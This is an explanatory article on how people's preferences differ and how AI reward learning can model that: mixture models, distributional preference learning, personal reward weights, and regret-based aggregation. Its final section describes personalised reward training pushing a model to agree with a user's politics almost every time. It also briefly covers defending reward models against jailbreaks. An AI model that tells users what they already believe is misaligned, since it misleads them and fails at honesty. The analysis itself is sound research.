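The match with the data does not prove that differences in patience cause inequality, because Kaplan and colleagues also get a realistic distribution of wealth with households that are all equally patient. Kaplan and Violante (2022), in *The Marginal Propensity to Consume in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, compared many models, including some whose households differ in their preferences. They conclude that models with a single asset can't match all the data at once. Some have either too little spending from windfalls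 or too little total wealth, and others leave the middle of the distribution with far too little wealth. Adding a second asset that is hard to sell can solve the problem.

Another solution is to assume that households differ in present bias. Li, Yang and Zhao (2025), in *Present-biased heterogeneity, marginal propensity to consume, and wealth distribution*, use this assumption to match both average spending from windfalls and the distribution of wealth in the United States, even if all wealth is easy to spend. The previous model instead explains these facts by what people own, and we can't choose between the two models using facts that both match.

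Whether a model gives everyone the same preferences can change the predicted effects of a policy. In the model of Li and colleagues, a financial education campaign that removed present bias would get people who don't foresee their own bias out of debt. It would also lower interest rates, which would hurt the savings of people who do foresee it. In a model where everyone is equally patient and consistent, there is no present bias for the campaign to remove. Evidence on patience has to come from outside these models, such as from the Global Preference Survey.

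### Populations played by a language model

All these methods need data on real choices, which is slow to collect. Some researchers now ask a language model to answer in the role of many different people. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how Canadians with different levels of skill would judge their government's AI strategy. It also mentions earlier simulations of vaccine campaigns, job fairs and a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents.

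A population of this kind can look varied and still have a single utility function. The same network produces every answer, and only the description in the prompt distinguishes one simulated person from another. This is the function U(x, θ) again, where θ is the description. If a description gives only age, sex and occupation, the model fills in everything else from what it has learned about people in general. Training on a pooled reward may make this worse, because it teaches the model to prefer the kind of answer that raters as a whole preferred.

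One remedy is a much longer description of each person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people and built an agent from each interview, in a paper now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). The agents then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and reproduced their subjects' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the subjects reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80 per cent of their own answers, the agents would reproduce 68 per cent.

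This measure sensibly allows for people's inconsistency, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the agents differ. Suppose 70 per cent of people answer yes to a question, and people repeat their answers 80 per cent of the time. A model that answers yes for everybody is right 70 per cent of the time, so it scores 70/80, or 87.5 per cent, even though all its agents give the same answer. The agents built from interviews probably did better than this, since richer information about each person made them more accurate, but we have to measure the variation between agents separately.

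*Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins in Simulating Health Care System Trust* (2025) used LLMs to simulate people's answers to questions about trust in health care. The simulated answers clustered more tightly around the middle of the scale than real people's answers did. On two of the questions, the simulated people were also less distrustful than real people by about 1.4 standard deviations. They did reproduce the broad similarity between people of different ages, genders and levels of education, but this is easy to reproduce when the simulated people are too much alike.

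We should expect a model that tries to be right about each person to lose some variation. In the Global Preference Survey, country, age, sex and self-rated maths skill explained between 11 and 17 per cent of the variation in preferences. If a model knew only these four things and gave its best guess for each person, the standard deviation of its answers would be between 33 and 41 per cent of the true one. It could restore the full variation by drawing each answer at random from the distribution for people with the same four characteristics. That would represent the population better, but it would double the average squared error for individuals. Researchers therefore have to choose between predicting individuals and representing the population.

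More information about each person should ease this conflict, but recent papers disagree about how much it helps. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer descriptions do not make simulated individuals faithful to the real ones. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) used the backgrounds and earlier answers of members of the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch survey, to simulate their answers to later questions, then compared these with the members' real answers. The simulations did best on questions with few possible answers. They did worse on subjective questions and those likely to draw diverse answers, where assuming a shared utility function does the most harm.

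## Learning separate reward functions for different people

Economists use what people buy to estimate how their tastes vary. AI researchers have developed similar methods for reward functions, first for machines that learn by watching people and later for language models.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain examples of behaviour, called demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward function. Researchers commonly assume that people choose a course of action with a probability proportional to e^(reward), as in the logit model.

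Suppose a robot watches Ada and Ben in a corridor with a café at the left end and a garden at the right. Each starts in the middle and may walk to either end or stay put. The three places are numbered −1, 0 and 1 from left to right, and the reward for ending at place x is w × x. Ada likes the café and has w = −3, while Ben likes the garden and has w = 3. The table shows the percentage of the time each person ends up at each place.

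| | Café | Middle | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 95.0 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 4.7 | 95.0 |
| Ada and Ben together | 47.6 | 4.7 | 47.6 |
| Best single reward function (w = 0) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

If the robot assumes that all the walks came from one person, the best fit is w = 0, because the average final position is the middle. This reward function gives standing in the corridor the same reward as going anywhere else, although Ada and Ben hardly ever stand there. A reward function with a separate number for each place would match the combined percentages exactly, but it would still predict that Ada goes to the garden half the time.

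The remedy is to fit several reward functions and work out which one each demonstration came from. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) credits Babes and colleagues with a 2011 version that uses the same two alternating steps as the economists' finite mixture models. In the corridor, a walk to the café has a 99.8 per cent chance of coming from the reward function with w = −3, so it counts almost entirely towards the next estimate of that function. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) instead uses these probabilities to draw a random sample of demonstrations for each reward function, then refits the function to its sample. Both approaches are slow because testing a reward function usually means solving a reinforcement learning problem to find the behaviour it implies.

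They can also get stuck. If both reward functions start at w = 0, every walk is equally likely to have come from either, so both get the same new estimate and never separate. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) reduce this risk in *LiMIIRL* by first grouping similar demonstrations and fitting a reward function to each group. They prove that this gives a nearly optimal starting point if the kinds of behaviour are different enough.

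Bayesian versions can also estimate how many reward functions there are. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a rule called the Chinese restaurant process, which tends to assign each new demonstration to a reward function that already has many, but sometimes creates a new one. In the simplest case, the tenth demonstration gets a new reward function with a probability of one in ten, before accounting for how well the demonstration fits the existing ones. All the reward functions share one network that describes the situation, and each adds a small network of its own, so a new one doesn't have to be learned from scratch.

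These methods group demonstrations rather than people, so if Ada goes to the café every morning and the garden every afternoon, they will find two reward functions for her. To find out whether people differ, we also need to know who gave each demonstration, which developers of language models often don't know.

### A spread of rewards from anonymous raters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students from low-income families. A chatbot trained with a pooled reward model therefore leaves the grants out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students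 who need the money.

Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the chance that answer a beats answer b is

P(a beats b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve is below z. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, a wins 92 per cent of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, it wins only 64 per cent of the time. Another version, called categorical, drops the bell curve and estimates the probability of each of several evenly spaced rewards.

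Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers mixed the two halves without labelling them, then measured how much of the variation in rewards came from differences between the answers' means and how much from the spread around each mean. When rewards were modelled as bell curves, differences between the means accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77 per cent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent in the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture showed that the model was missing relevant information.

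They also used the spread to make reward models less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to give a harmful answer. The cautious version scores each answer by the reward it has only a 1 per cent chance of falling below. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often its scores matched raters' choice of the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt.

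| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer (%) | Agrees about helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary, mixed data | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Categorical, mixed data, average score | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical, mixed data, cautious score | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The cautious score roughly halves the ordinary model's failure rate but lowers helpfulness by two points. Caution works better for some disagreements than for others, and it would make the college chatbot worse. Suppose the information about grants is worth 10 to a fifth of the students and −1 to the rest, and leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. The information's average value is 1.2, so a chatbot that maximised the average would include it. A cautious chatbot would score it at −1 and leave it out.

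The spread is also a doubtful measure of how much people differ. Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator of the usual kind can reliably recover the variance of people's reward differences from any number of anonymous comparisons. Distributional preference learning produces an estimate by adding assumptions, such as that the rewards of the two answers are independent, although someone who loves long answers probably dislikes short ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count a rater's passing mistakes as hidden context, so a wide spread may mean only that the question was hard. A developer can use the spread to find questions worth examining, but not to learn why it is wide.

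### Why a third option helps

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that anonymous raters can reveal more by choosing from three answers instead of two.

The corridor shows why. Suppose half the people are like Ada, half are like Ben, and each makes one anonymous choice. If we offer only the café and the garden, half choose each. If we offer the café and the middle, Ada's type nearly always chooses the café and Ben's type nearly always chooses the middle, so the choices again split evenly. The same happens with the middle and the garden. People who don't care where they go would produce the same data. But if we offer all three places, only 4.7 per cent of Ada's and Ben's types choose the middle, compared with 33.3 per cent of the indifferent people. The same problem would arise with short, medium and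 long answers if half the people preferred short answers and half preferred long ones.

Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved the general result for economists' mixed logit models in 2012. With unlimited people and at least three options, a single choice from each person determines the whole distribution of tastes, even without a full ranking. The result assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the features vary enough (including near zero), that the options people see don't depend on their tastes, and that extreme tastes are rare enough.

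Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people choosing phrases such as "act wild and crazy" to describe themselves. Each person had one of three personalities, the second being the exact opposite of the first, and made one choice. They used an algorithm to try to identify the personalities from these choices and train a language model for each. The table shows how often the best model for each personality correctly predicted new choices.

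| Training method | Personality 1 (%) | Personality 2 (%) | Personality 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| Hidden types, choices from two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| Hidden types, choices from three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Known types, with plenty of data | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

With three options, the algorithm did better for the two opposite personalities and slightly worse for the third. Part of the gain may come from the extra option itself, because anyone's choice from three phrases carries more information than a choice from two. All the methods with hidden types also did much worse than models trained on known types. The theorem guarantees the right answer given data from enough people, but it doesn't specify how many are needed.

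### Grouping raters who agree

Comparisons are much more useful if a developer knows which ones came from the same rater. In 2024, Chanwoo Park and colleagues proposed a clustering method that fits one reward model per group of raters. It fits the groups and models together, assigning each rater to the group whose model best predicts that rater's choices.

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried a version of this on a well-known set of human judgements about summaries of Reddit posts. They selected 21 raters and trained a small language model, GPT-Neo-1.3B, to predict their choices. The model also learned a list of 16 numbers to represent each rater. They used these lists to split the raters into two groups and trained a reward model for each. On comparisons held back from training, a reward model trained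 on the pooled data picked the summary that the rater had preferred 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 53.2 and 52.7 per cent for the two group models.

Shashidhar and colleagues conclude that the group models are better aligned with their raters, but the evidence is thin. None of the models did much better than guessing, which would score 50 per cent. The paper doesn't give a margin of error or the pooled model's score for each group. If one group was easier to predict, the pooled model may have done as well on it as that group's own model.

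The groups may not be real. In a trial with 21 raters and lists of eight numbers, the strongest reported similarities between raters were 0.80 and −0.88, on a scale from −1 to 1. But 21 raters make 210 pairs, and if the lists were random, we would expect about two pairs to be at least that far from zero. With lists of 16 numbers for 21 raters, the strongest reported similarity was 0.45, which would easily arise by chance. A trial with 40 raters gave 0.68 and −0.73, which could also arise by chance because 40 raters make 780 pairs.

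Chidambaram and colleagues had more success with simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each user answered 32 survey questions on topics such as politics and religion, with probabilities taken from real polls in that country. Without using country labels, their algorithm estimated each user's probability of belonging to each type and trained one language model per type. Compared with a single model, the best model for each country predicted choices more accurately by 2.9 percentage points in Britain, which had the fewest users, and by 1.3 points in Pakistan, but less accurately by 1.7 points in Indonesia and 0.7 points in Mexico. The models did separate preferred answers from rejected ones more strongly in all four countries. So grouping was not a clear improvement for everyone, even with 32 choices per user and real differences between countries.

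### Personal weights on shared features

Clustering gives everyone in a group the same reward function. A more flexible approach gives each person i their own:

r_i(x, y) = φ(x, y)·θ_i

Here φ(x, y) is a list of features of the answer y to the prompt x, and is the same for everybody. The list θ_i contains the weight that person i gives each feature. The dot means the sum of the features weighted by θ_i, as in mixed logit.

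Suppose the features are detail and warmth. One answer scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, and a second scores 1 and 2. If Ada's weights are 1 and 0.5, the answers are worth 3.5 and 2 to her, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that she will choose the first 82 per cent of the time. If Ben's weights are −0.5 and 1, the answers are worth −0.5 and 1.5 to him, and the model predicts that he will choose the first 12 per cent of the time.

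In practice the features come from inside a language model and have no such convenient names. Liu and colleagues report 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small model, and 12,288 for GPT-3. To determine all of one person's weights from pairwise choices alone, we would need at least as many comparisons as features, so Ada would have to judge more than 4,000 pairs of answers. Personalisation is practical only if a few combinations of features capture most of what people disagree about.

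Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, look for such combinations. For each comparison, they subtract the features of the rejected behaviour from those of the preferred one, then use principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most. A new user makes a few choices, and the method gives more weight to the directions that predict those choices well.

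They tested it on simulated machines. In one task, a robot arm works in a kitchen where each user wants a different job done, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. The table shows how often each method predicted a user's preferences, and how often a robot trained on the resulting reward did what the user wanted. Variational preference learning is an earlier method that uses a neural network to summarise each rater's choices.

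| Method | Two jobs: predictions (%) | Two jobs: success (%) | Four jobs: predictions (%) | Four jobs: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everybody | 50.0 | 27 | 55.3 | 0 |
| Variational preference learning | 50.4 | 36 | 51.7 | 10 |
| Personal weights, raters known | 100.0 | 83 | 78.4 | 66 |
| Personal weights, raters anonymous | 90.4 | 33 | 72.2 | 5 |

With two jobs, the pooled reward did no better than chance, as we would expect from the corridor example. Personal weights worked well when the training data identified the raters. When the raters were anonymous, the reward model still predicted well, but the robots trained with it performed poorly. With four jobs, for example, a reward model that was right 72 per cent of the time produced a robot that succeeded 5 per cent of the time. Most research on personalised language models measures only the accuracy of predictions,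 so its results may be less encouraging than they seem.

The anonymous version doesn't contradict the result about pairwise choices. If opposite tastes cancel out, principal component analysis finds the same directions whichever behaviour people preferred in each pair. The method then learns how behaviours differ, and it learns what a user wants only from that user's own choices. Kalra and colleagues' simulated users were also unusually simple, since each cared about a single objective.

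The same formula can describe people who share the same values but differ in how reliably they judge. Everyone's θ_i is then a multiple of one shared list. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model a rater's reliability as depending on characteristics such as age or expertise. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, a rater with a reliability of 2 chooses it 88 per cent of the time and a rater with a reliability of ½ chooses it 62 per cent of the time. A rater with negative reliability tends to choose the worse answer. In the corridor, this model could describe Ben as someone who shares Ada's love of the café but keeps choosing wrongly. His choices fit that description as well as they fit a love of the garden, so the developer has to decide which is more plausible.

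### Adapting from a few choices

A developer can use a neural network to predict a new person's next choice from their earlier ones, instead of estimating that person's weights directly. The network needs no retraining, because it has learned from many other people how past choices relate to later ones. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) find in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that this approach can fail for people unlike those in the training data.

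They analyse a simple network that takes the difference between the two options in each earlier choice, makes it positive or negative depending on which option the person chose, and averages the results. It then multiplies this average by a fixed table of numbers to estimate what the person wants. But choices level off as preferences get stronger, as they did with the summaries, so the average grows much more slowly than the preference. No fixed table can correct this for everybody, even with unlimited choices.

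Sun and colleagues' proof covers only this simple kind of network, so they overstate the result when they describe it as a fundamental limit of pairwise choices. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied pairwise choices from one person determine that person's weights in the linear model, so a network that could perform the right calculation would not have this problem.

Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose, since we usually decide faster when we care more. In a standard model of decision-making, evidence for the two options builds up at random until it reaches a threshold, and

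strength of preference = ½ × (average choice) / (average time)

where choosing one option counts as 1 and choosing the other as −1. When a preference grows from 1 to 3, the average choice only doubles, from 0.46 to 0.91, but the average time also falls by about a third. The ratio therefore triples, as it should.

Sun and colleagues tested this on data from an experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods. Given 16 choices from a type of person not included in its training data, the language model GPT-2 correctly predicted 63.1 per cent of their other choices without response times and 70.5 per cent with them. Given four choices, the figures were 58.1 and 60.5 per cent. In a simulation, response times greatly improved predictions for unfamiliar types but made them slightly worse for familiar ones.

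It isn't clear how well this would work for chatbots. People can compare two snacks at a glance, but they have to read two answers before choosing between them, so a slow choice may just mean the answers were long. The food experiment also started from each person's ratings of every food, which already contained most of the information about their tastes.

### What to do with different rewards

A developer can know what each type of person wants and still not know what to build. The earlier summaries example had three equally common types. Type A strongly preferred long summaries, type B strongly preferred short ones and type C slightly preferred medium ones. Suppose the developer knows all their rewards exactly.

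| Policy | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Short or long at random | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Always medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Each type's favourite | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.00 |

A developer who wants one policy with the highest average reward can choose short summaries, long ones or any mixture of the two. Max-min training instead maximises the reward of the type of person who does worst, which leads to medium-length summaries. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed it for language models in 2024, using several reward models.

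Chidambaram and colleagues prefer to minimise the largest regret of any type, where a type's regret is how much less it gets than it would from a policy designed for it alone. Always writing medium summaries gives types A and B a regret of 3 each. Choosing between short and long summaries at random gives them a regret of 2 each and type C a regret of 1, so the random mixture is better under this rule.

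Regret has a technical advantage over max-min because a constant added to all of one type's rewards cancels out when we calculate regret. Adding 10 to all of type C's rewards, for example, would change none of its choices, but type C would then never be the worst off, so max-min would switch from medium summaries to the random mixture. Both rules still depend on the scale of each type's rewards, which we can't compare between people using their choices alone.

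Chidambaram and colleagues train a policy with low regret by repeatedly measuring each type's regret and giving more weight to data from types whose regret is high. For the simulated users from four countries, the largest regret was 3.18 with a single ordinary model and 1.73 with this method. Mexico had the largest regret in both cases, even though Britain and Indonesia had fewer users, so the worst-served group need not be the smallest. For the three personalities, the largest regret fell from 4.14 to 3.44.

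Protecting the worst-off type can leave everyone else much worse off. If a change gives one user in a hundred 0.1 and takes 3 from each of the others, max-min training will make the change as long as that user remains the worst off. A group that the algorithm fails to identify as a type gets no protection. Raters may also have a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can already gain by misreporting their preferences to a pooled reward model. Under a rule based on regret, a rater could seem to have more at stake just by choosing more consistently.

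Giving each type its own policy avoids these conflicts, and in the example it more than doubles the average reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to moving from an election with one winner to an election with several. Separate policies work only when people can receive different answers. A committee that needs a single summary for its minutes, for example, still has to choose one.

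### The costs of personalisation

The first drawback of learning separate reward functions is that it takes more data. Saravanan and colleagues propose that developers personalise only where people have lasting disagreements, but finding these means asking the same people many questions twice. In their simulations, 64 or fewer repeats per question were enough to choose the right response reliably. For the same simulated cases, their mathematical guarantee would require about 9,000 repeats to be 95 per cent sure about a single question.

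A developer who wants one policy for the average, or for the worst-off type, can collect the data once from a panel of raters who agree to answer many questions. Ordinary users then don't have to provide any. A policy for each person needs data from every user, including new ones, and may work badly for a new user until they have made a few dozen choices. Training a separate language model for each type also multiplies the computation required, although learning personal weights on shared features takes much less.

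Personalisation also reduces privacy. A list of weights that predicts which answers somebody will like describes that person, and it may reveal their politics or religion even if they have never mentioned them. Anonymous training protects the raters but not the user, whose own choices the system still needs. Recording response times would also reveal what people hesitate over. A company could reduce the risk by keeping the weights on the user's device or letting users delete them, but the most accurate methods will tend to be those that use the most information about the user.

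Finally, a personal reward function may reinforce what a user already thinks. Suppose Ada chooses answers that agree with her politics over answers that challenge them 73 per cent of the time, which means that agreement is worth 1 unit of reward to her. Training multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(1/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If that model was equally likely to agree or disagree and τ is 0.25, the new model will agree with her 98 per cent of the time, even though she preferred the challenging answer about one time in four. Her later choices won't do much to correct this, because she will rarely see an agreeable answer alongside a challenging one.

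Pooling people's ratings doesn't solve the problem, since a pooled model may agree with the majority just as reliably and give everyone the same slant. With a linear reward, a developer could fix the weight on accuracy for everyone and let only the weights on features such as length and tone vary between people. This would require knowing which features measure accuracy. If raters tend to call an answer accurate when they agree with it, the feature that seems to measure accuracy may partly measure agreement.
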